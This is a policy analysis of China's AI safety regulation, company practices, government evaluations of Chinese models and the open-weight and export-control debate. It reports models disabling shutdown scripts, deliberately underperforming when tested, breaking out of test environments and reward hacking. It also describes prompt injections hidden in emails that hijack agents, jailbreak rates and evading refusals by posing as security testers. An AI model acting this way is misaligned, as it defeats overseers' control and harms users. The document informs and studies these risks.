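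None of the 31 is about helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and none is about a model evading its operators' control.

A developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each kind of political or discriminatory output and at least 20 for every other kind. The model passes if at least 90% of a random sample of its answers are acceptable. In a separate test, it must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

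A 90% pass mark is reasonable for offensive or embarrassing answers, but it would be useless for questions about weapons, because someone who wants to make a pathogen can ask the same question many times and needs only one useful answer.

China issued its first national standards on AI security in 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, found that the final versions still focused on current harms rather than emerging risks from frontier models.

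The registration rules cover only services offered to the public in China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering it. An accident during training or private testing, like the cryptocurrency mining on Alibaba's cloud or the Hugging Face break-in, would probably happen before the regulator had any reason to look at the model.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

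TC260 deals with loss of control in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, and has published a new version every September since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes the first two versions. The third is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| Version | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
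| 2.0, September 2025 | AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle of governance |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Models have already resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into real systems; AI is beginning to improve itself |

The earlier versions described a future possibility, but in version 3.0 TC260 describes incidents that industry reports say have already happened. Some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Models have also broken out of an isolated test environment and into outside systems to raise their scores. This description fits the Hugging Face break-in, although TC260 names no company. TC260 adds that AI now shows signs of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better ones,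 and that people may be unable to predict or control its pace and direction.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) treated version 2.0 as a guide to how China's technical experts and policy advisers think, and saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In version 3.0, TC260 is fairly candid about open models, given how many Chinese companies publish their weights. It acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards and that a developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them.

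Biological risks have had less public attention. Version 2.0 included the danger that extremists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about the misuse of AI for such weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The regulator has also flagged risks where AI meets biology, according to a September 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

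The framework covers much more than catastrophes. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and TC260 uses it for everything from hallucinations to foreign policy. The framework lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. According to a commentary on the South Korean site OhmyNews, it also includes risks that American documents leave out, such as threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. American officials who read that China takes "AI safety" seriously should therefore check which of these risks the claim refers to.

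### How much of this is binding

The framework is voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. That gives companies some reason to read it, since a benchmark can later become a requirement.

TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" in the framework's opening principles. It also wants regulators to act promptly against dangers to national security and human survival, but it proposes no general pause or limit on training.

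Officials also admit that the testing is incomplete. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by 央广网, the website of China's national radio, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said China still lacked regular professional testing for polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. The admission is significant because it came three years after registration began and from an agency that helped to write the framework.

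China is tightening its rules for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the founder and head of Concordia AI, told reporters it would be the first of its kind in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

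The appendix on agents in version 3.0 suggests what such a standard might contain. According to OhmyNews, each agent would have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person would have to approve its high-risk actions, and the operator would cancel its credentials when retiring it. These ordinary computer security precautions would reduce the damage from many agent accidents, but an agent able to steal another user's credentials could get around several of them.

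TC260 now has a working group for AI safety standards, and its leaders come from both sides of the Chinese approach. The chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and one vice-chair works at a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the priorities TC260 published a few days later included agents, safeguards, personal data and chatbots that imitate people. Biological weapons and loss of control are not on the list by name, though work on agents could cover some loss-of-control risks.

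Legislation is moving more slowly. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the clause contained no new legal requirements. In August 2026 a senior foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates while holding back from new binding law.

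### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

After Britain and the United States created government bodies to test frontier models, foreign researchers wondered whether China would do the same. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after that summer's Shanghai conference, explains that CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions and that its Chinese name means "network". Tsinghua University provides its address and many of its leading staff. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry.

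The association's leaders are well connected. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, is its main spokeswoman, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. But in 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It existed mainly to speak for China abroad and could do little testing or research itself. Geopolitechs expected even the diplomatic role to pass to the world AI organisation that China was then proposing, which became WAICO.

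This could complicate the exchange of testing methods that Scott Bessent has suggested. CAISI and UK AISI can both test models and speak for their governments. In China, the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT have the expertise, but the CAC has most of the authority. The United States has also put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it. The listing does not forbid conversation, but according to AI Frontiers it will probably discourage contact.

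### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance linked to CAICT. The text closely followed the commitments that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework setting out the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

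In July 2025, CnAISDA presented a version of the Chinese commitments with a little more on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek was absent from this second round. The company may have disagreed, been indifferent or wanted to avoid attention, but it has not made its reason clear.

AI Frontiers found that compliance with the Seoul promises was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published safety framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

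The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) with Concordia AI. The framework covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, and sets two thresholds for each, a "yellow line" and a "red line". Below the yellow line, a developer may deploy a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards and restrict who can use the model. Beyond the red line, development or deployment should stop. The laboratory released test results for Chinese and foreign models alongside the framework, and ran some of the tests with software written by UK AISI.

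That makes it very similar in subject and method to the better American frameworks. But the laboratory is a research institute, and its red lines do not apply to DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose models have far more users.

There are some signs of change inside the companies too. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on how DeepSeek limits reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. The department could matter a lot because ByteDance is one of China's largest developers, but only if its staff can delay a product that other managers want to launch. DeepSeek may be limiting reward hacking because a model that cheats on its tasks is a poor product, but the work is useful for safety either way, since some of the agents that broke out of tests in 2026 seem to have done so to score well.

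DeepSeek also published a safety assessment of R1, but only in September 2025, with the paper about the model in *Nature*. Other people had been running the model since its release that January.

### How the companies score

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. For its Summer 2026 index, it used public documents, benchmark results and a questionnaire to collect evidence on nine companies. The evidence ran up to 3 June and covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. One of the seven was Zeng Yi, the Chinese researcher who has argued for "better slow than sorry" and is among CnAISDA's leaders.

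| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
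| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three top-ranked companies are American-owned, but Z.ai and Alibaba both ranked above xAI, and Mistral ranked last despite Europe's strict AI law. No company scored above a D+ for "existential safety", which means plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's.

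The Chinese companies' best grades are for current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta. Their worst grades include risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on those tests. The Chinese registration rules also concentrate on current harms and leave out most catastrophic ones. The resemblance may be partly a coincidence, since the institute counts privacy, watermarks and military use under current harms. But we would expect it if Chinese companies mostly did the safety work their regulator checks. The reviewers also thought the companies' ratings owed more to regulation than to their own initiative, and called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity" towards highly advanced AI.

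They also praised Z.ai for being more open than its Chinese peers and for having a working system for responding to incidents. They praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

The index favours companies that publish a lot, particularly in English. From outside, a company that tests for biological risks in private looks much like one that never tests for them. The index's benchmarks are mainly in English and come largely from American institutions. An American institute can also more easily miss a document that exists only in Chinese. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the questionnaire. Some indicators also reward agreement with Western efforts or with the institute itself. Companies get credit for following the EU's code of practice, answering the questionnaire and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute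 organised.

This probably makes the Chinese grades too low, but it is unlikely to explain all of the gap. Mistral and xAI publish in English and still did worse than Z.ai and Alibaba. Alibaba ignored the questionnaire and scored 0.87 out of 4.3, almost the same as Z.ai's 0.88. A safety framework is also meant to be a public promise, so a company that keeps its framework private has not really made that promise.

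Z.ai and DeepSeek both received lower overall grades than in the previous edition. OpenAI's and xAI's grades also fell, so the drop may reflect stricter grading. Either way, the grades give no sign that the regulator's growing interest in frontier risk had changed company practice by June.

### Compliance or real concern?

Many outsiders think "AI safety" in China is mainly a legal duty to control what models say. The registration test and the company grades support this view. In November 2025 CAICT, which helps write China's standards and organises company commitments, published a 58-page AI safety report that ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. TC260's 90-page study of agents dealt mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to the summary in Concordia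 AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

Others think frontier risk has become a real concern. They can point to the changes in TC260's framework, the Shanghai laboratory's thresholds, the warnings from CAC officials and statements by top party leaders. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior leaders, told the Davos forum that unrestrained competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver cannot accelerate confidently without working brakes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Eighteen months later, Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

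In Ding's comparison, the brakes are there to let the car go faster. Chinese policymakers generally talk about AI the same way, as a technology they can govern while they spread it through the economy. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily dismissed the American executives' calls for a slower pace as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. A government that rejects a pause may still sincerely fear an accident if it thinks standards and inspections will be enough to prevent one. American officials have mostly taken the same view.

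Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, has a more strategic explanation for China's tighter rules and its willingness to slow model releases. She thinks Beijing is in a decade-long competition over whose AI the developing world will use and who will set the global rules. A reputation for safe products would help China compete, which would give it a reason to be careful that has little to do with censorship or extinction.

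There is good evidence that the experts and officials who write China's standards are really concerned about AI safety, but much less evidence that the companies building the models are. TC260 devoted space to models that deceive their testers, which would be hard to explain if it cared only about political content. But nearly everything written about such risks is a warning, a recommendation or a draft, whereas the content tests can stop a launch.

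A compliance culture is not necessarily bad for frontier safety, because companies that do what the regulator checks will test for biological risks if those are added to the checks. The CAC has the power to add them, and has already used its power to delay a whole industry's products. The mandatory standard for agents will therefore be a better test of China's intentions than another version of the framework. If the standard requires developers to show before public release that an agent cannot get out of its test environment, Chinese practice could improve within a year or two. If it mostly requires labels, logs and identity numbers, the sceptics will have a stronger case.

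A company that tests only for what is on the official list may not look for new kinds of dangerous behaviour. No standard can fully fix this, because developers are usually the first to see such behaviour. The American companies at the top of the index are somewhat better in this respect, though the reviewers criticised four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) for weakening or abandoning their promises to pause.

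### Concordia AI's two roles

Much of what English-speaking readers know about this subject comes from Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter and a yearly survey, *State of AI Safety in China*. The survey's 2026 edition appeared on 14 July. Tse is also the expert journalists quote. Concordia takes part in the work it describes. It helped write the Shanghai laboratory's framework, runs its own platform for monitoring frontier model risks, and holds a safety forum at the Shanghai conference.

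A reader who finds the same encouraging picture in the newsletter, the framework and a Reuters story may therefore be relying on one group, Concordia AI, for all three. Concordia AI wants foreigners to engage with Chinese safety work and needs good relations with the institutions it covers, so it has reasons to present that work as serious.

That does not make its reporting unreliable. The newsletter also reports that China's standards neglect frontier risks and that CAICT put loss of control low on its list. Those findings go against the newsletter's interest, so they deserve more trust than its optimistic ones. The optimistic findings are most convincing when the original Chinese document is public, as TC260's framework is.

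### What outsiders cannot see

Chinese institutions run more safety tests than they publish. CAICT's benchmark includes questions about whether a model wants power or is hostile to humanity, but ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* notes that the benchmark's May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination. All fifteen models tested made things up more than 10% of the time. Other CAICT tests have found serious risks in Chinese models, but CAICT removed the names from most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A Chinese company may still learn how its own model did, but results without names don't help a hospital in Malaysia choose between Qwen and Kimi.

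The results of the registration tests are not public either, so outsiders cannot tell how many models failed or what changes the regulator required. They also cannot see how Chinese companies use their newest models internally, how many people work on safety, or whether any company has ever stopped a release. A shortage of advanced chips may also limit how much testing the companies can do. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, lists safety evaluation among the work that needs these chips.

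American companies hide some of the same things, but several of them have let outside organisations test models before release and have published the results, which foreigners can use to check the companies' promises. A Chinese developer could do the same without waiting for a treaty. It would take little work to publish what it already tests for, and the results, on the day it releases a model.

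## How Chinese models test, and what open release changes

Many Chinese companies release their models' weights, so foreign government bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI can download the models and test them without waiting for the developers to publish safety results.

### DeepSeek in 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, describes an early comparison. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.

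CAISI tested whether malicious instructions could divert an agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model does not refuse it, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests and the American models to 8%.

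The gap is too large to be chance, but the figures have limits. "12 times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and the difference would matter a lot to a company using the agent. The 94% counts requests the model answered, and a bad answer may be no help to a criminal. The American government also had an interest in the result. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But anyone who doubts the numbers can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the tests.

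CAISI (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. The evaluation covered only capability, so it doesn't show whether V4 Pro is easier or harder to misuse than R1-0528.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* calls the safeguards on Chinese models "consistently weak". Its example is a DeepSeek model that complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and online scams. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is less one-sided.

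CAISI hid malicious instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents that an agent was reading. It chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the closed American models.

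The safeguards against misuse were more uneven. CAISI gave the model 30 hacking requests with openly malicious purposes. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI asked it to work as an agent and develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), it refused none of the ten tasks. Its refusals seem to depend on whether the request sounds criminal. American models share this weakness to some extent, since the hackers who misused Claude Code got past its refusals by posing as security testers.

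GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured how willing the model was to answer and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that its safeguards are weak but not that it could help anyone make a weapon.

CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their companies put around them, but ran GLM-5.2 without any, as someone who had downloaded it would. This is a fair comparison of what users would encounter in practice, but not of how carefully each company trained its model.

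The joint test of Kimi K3 later that month mainly measured its hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers also had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best results by closed models were six and seven out of ten.

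One success in ten attempts is too little data to establish the success rate, which could be below 1% or above 40%. If it were 10% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. But a real company might notice the first failed attempt. The simulated network had no defenders, the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and the designers had included a route for an attacker to find.

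In these tests, the American models ran with their extra filters off because the testers wanted to measure the most each model could do. A criminal with an ordinary account would face those filters, so he might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model. The tests may therefore overstate how much the American lead in ability matters to him.

The joint test covered only hacking, so it gives no evidence about biological weapons. A little evidence about loss of control comes from Ding and Anderson, who report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI testing environment but did not try to breach other companies' websites.

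Open models narrowed the gap with closed ones at hacking during the year, according to a UK AISI analysis described in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the institute did the analysis. Closed models aren't secure either. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system the institute tested.

### Concordia AI's Risk Monitor

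Concordia AI runs its own tests on Chinese and foreign models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitor gives each model a risk index in each of four areas. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which summarises the monitor's first report, the highest index any model had reached rose over a year by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

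The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in all four areas. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then fell, at least on cyberattack. GPT and Claude are among the most capable models, so safeguards must lower the index a lot. Concordia AI had little reason to favour the American models, so its results are useful support for CAISI's findings.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2026), announced two further rounds. The May round showed that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. The August round showed that the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

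The risk index can rise even as safeguards improve, if models' abilities grow faster. But some of the increase may come from a change in the tests, because Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July. The index is also not a probability, so a model whose index doubles is not necessarily twice as likely to cause an accident.

The lack of progress on loss of control is more worrying for other countries than the ranking of companies. The May finding was about frontier models in general, so a country that used only American AI would still have the problem.

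### What publication removes

All these safeguard tests measure a model as its developer made it. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 says people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, even if the safeguards resist jailbreaks well. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model.

So a better refusal score offers less protection once a model is openly released. If DeepSeek had matched the American figure of 8% in 2025, casual users would have found R1-0528 much harder to misuse, but a competent hacking group could still have removed the refusals. Good refusals on an open model mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. There may be many such people, but they are probably not the most dangerous.

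Resistance to hijacking is different because it protects the user. A bank that runs GLM-5.2 doesn't want its agent to be easier to hijack, so it will leave that protection in place. CAISI's hijacking results are therefore a good guide to whether an honest company should use a Chinese model, but its refusal results are less useful for judging what criminals can do with one.

A developer can also try to leave a dangerous ability out of the model, as Moonshot did when it removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attacker who removes such a model's refusals gains less. They might be able to train the ability back in, but they would need data, skill and computing power. For an open model, leaving the ability out is a more promising safeguard than training the model to refuse.

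Once a model is published, its developer can also no longer ban users, the way Anthropic banned the hackers on Claude Code. Nor can it correct a mistake in copies people have already downloaded. If Moonshot discovered next month that Kimi K3 was much better at designing pathogens than anyone had realised, it could publish a safer version, but every existing copy would keep working.

Size partly limits this freedom. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has. Most people who want to run the model must rent machines or buy access from a company that has them, and that company could monitor its customers. Governments can still regulate much of the use of very large open models through the companies that host them. This won't work against a foreign state with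 its own data centres, or for smaller models that run on cheaper hardware.

### Why the release decision matters more than the country

Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson. Foreigners must use the full model through a service, where the operator can refuse requests and close accounts. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, so it can do neither to people who run downloaded copies. For stopping misuse, the closed Chinese model is therefore like Claude, and the open American one is like Kimi K3.

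Chinese laboratories have also gained abilities from American open models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that many of them began by building on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. A strict American law on how companies run their services would not have prevented this, because Meta had already released the weights. The same is true in Europe, where the French company Mistral also publishes weights.

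Open release makes protection against misuse depend more on the least cautious developer. If ten developers keep a dangerous ability private and an eleventh openly releases a model that has it, attackers everywhere can use it, whether the eleventh is in Beijing, Paris or California. The ten developers' caution still limits attackers' access to more dangerous abilities, but not to those the open model already has.

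At present, however, it is most likely to be in China. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3 beat it at hacking a month later. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* observes that American companies keep even their trailing models closed while China apparently shares its best. A government worried about published models therefore has good reason to pay attention to Chinese ones, because Chinese companies publish strong models. The same reasoning would apply equally to an American company that did so.

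In Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China specialist Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, not on who made the model. Her argument is a good answer to an American company worried about sending its data to China but a poor one to misuse, because the attacker may own and operate the server. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

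The country of origin still matters for some risks, such as political slant. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones did. Origin also determines which government can block a model's release, so Washington can stop an American company from releasing weights but can only try to persuade Beijing to stop a Chinese one.

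### The case for openness

Open weights make independent testing easier, as the tests above show. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and published the results, favourable and unfavourable, without needing Z.ai's permission. It also checked DeepSeek's claims about V4 Pro and showed that they were too generous. Testers of a closed model depend much more on the developer, particularly if they want to test it with the filters switched off.

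Outsiders can examine the published weights, but companies usually keep the training data and code private. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some research suggests that an attacker needs relatively few resources to plant harmful material in a model's training data, whatever the model's size. Someone looking only at the finished weights might never detect the effect of that material.

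Price and independence matter too. CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, by up to 53%. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that open weights let a business control its own data and running costs, and that Indian companies already use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Open release also helps defenders, because a hospital or ministry can use an open model to look for flaws in its own software without sending the code to anyone. Anthropic gives its strongest model for this work, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which don't include most of the world's hospitals. But attackers can use an open model in the same way, and they need to find only one flaw that the hospital hasn't fixed. Open release therefore helps defenders much more if they have the staff to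 fix the flaws they find.

Both sides of this argument have money at stake. Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who says leading American AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Those companies would benefit if a ban removed cheaper competitors. Open release wins Chinese developers users abroad and, according to Tech Policy Press, may also improve how those users see China. These interests are a reason to examine each side's claims carefully, but they don't make CAISI's finding about safeguards any less true.

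A sensible middle position would be to allow open release for most models and restrict it for those that pass a dangerous threshold, such as being able to attack a well-defended network without help. Kimi K3 has not clearly reached that threshold. It completed an attack on an undefended test network in one of ten attempts, and the network had a route deliberately left open.

### China's debate about its own models

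On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The newsletter AI Under Heaven reads this as less than a promise that China will keep publishing its best models. Xi used a four-character slogan, "open source and openness", that dates from a 2017 policy document and covers sharing almost any research or technology useful to AI, so Beijing could honor it even if China's best models were no longer released openly.

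Officials were already considering restrictions. Nine days before the speech, news came out that the Commerce Ministry had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about foreign access, according to CNAS (2026), and the options went as far as barring public release. Kendra Schaefer, on the Trivium China Podcast, sees Beijing balancing the competitiveness of its models, security risks and its own ability to control the technology.

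Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, a day early. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, had been surprised that Beijing would allow it. Tech Policy Press concludes that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They may have been right about these three, but China's registration tests leave out the dangers that worry foreigners most, so officials could have made that judgement without testing for them.

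Jamestown's title refers to tiered governance, meaning stricter rules for some open models than for others. Chinese companies have begun to make such distinctions. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Ding and Anderson report that before publishing the weights in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. This is close to what a careful American developer does with a closed model, except that Z.ai then made the weights available to everyone.

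In November, Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. With Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship's weights, four leading developers had become more cautious within about four months. Ding and Anderson connect the recent changes to the government's plans for export controls. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 before the government published the draft controls, so it at least was not simply responding to them, though it had attended the Commerce Ministry's meeting.

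Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave a safety reason, saying that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach the point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Whatever the motive, foreigners can check the result, since CAISI and UK AISI could give Kimi K3.1 Pro the same tests they gave Kimi K3. Moonshot's method works if the new model is worse at developing exploits but still as good at ordinary programming.

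### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export freely. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts 23 AI technologies among them, of which the draft would ban six and require licences for 17. The public could comment until 15 November. The main provisions for AI are as follows:

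| Treatment in the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ban | Tools that write and disguise malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems; high-performance agents for such sensitive settings; models trained on China's "core data" and provided as services |
| Licence | Weights, source code and training methods of the most advanced models; most models trained on "important data"; AI that helps find software flaws |
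| Automatic licence after registration | Open-source development; running a model in a Chinese company's own data centres abroad; joint research |
| No control | Technology that is already public; use through websites, apps and APIs |

A model counts as one of the most advanced if it meets any of three conditions, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached this level, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
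- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had passed this mark, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.
- It is among the world's ten best on a public ranking of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

These are poor measures of danger. GLM-5.2 was the best open model at hacking in June 2026, but it has fewer than two trillion parameters. A company could design its next model to stay just under the limit. Under the third condition, a model could need a licence because it ranked among the safest in the world. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly there to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property, which would explain why they depend on how advanced a model is. The ban on malicious-code tools and the licences for flaw-finding AI are closer to safety rules.

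The Commerce Ministry gives safety as its main reason for the proposed export controls. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson says the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control while supporting open-source development. The spokesperson also promises that companies could go ahead with exports involving open-source development once they had registered them.

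Because of that promise, the draft could have little effect on open release. If the promise covers publishing the weights of a model like Kimi K3, Moonshot would only have to register before putting the next one online. If the final rules define open-source development more narrowly, officials could stop the release. Concordia AI's newsletter headed its analysis "not the end of open weight". The law firm warns companies that the automatic licences are only proposals and do not yet exempt them from anything.

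The duty to register exports took effect immediately, before any of the licences or bans, and it covers companies that license model weights to foreign users. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at companies that post their weights online. But on 20 November the law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that it was still unsettled which activities companies had to register.

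The draft exempts technology that is already public, so in the short term it may encourage companies with models above the limits to publish them before the rules are final. The rules would also not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

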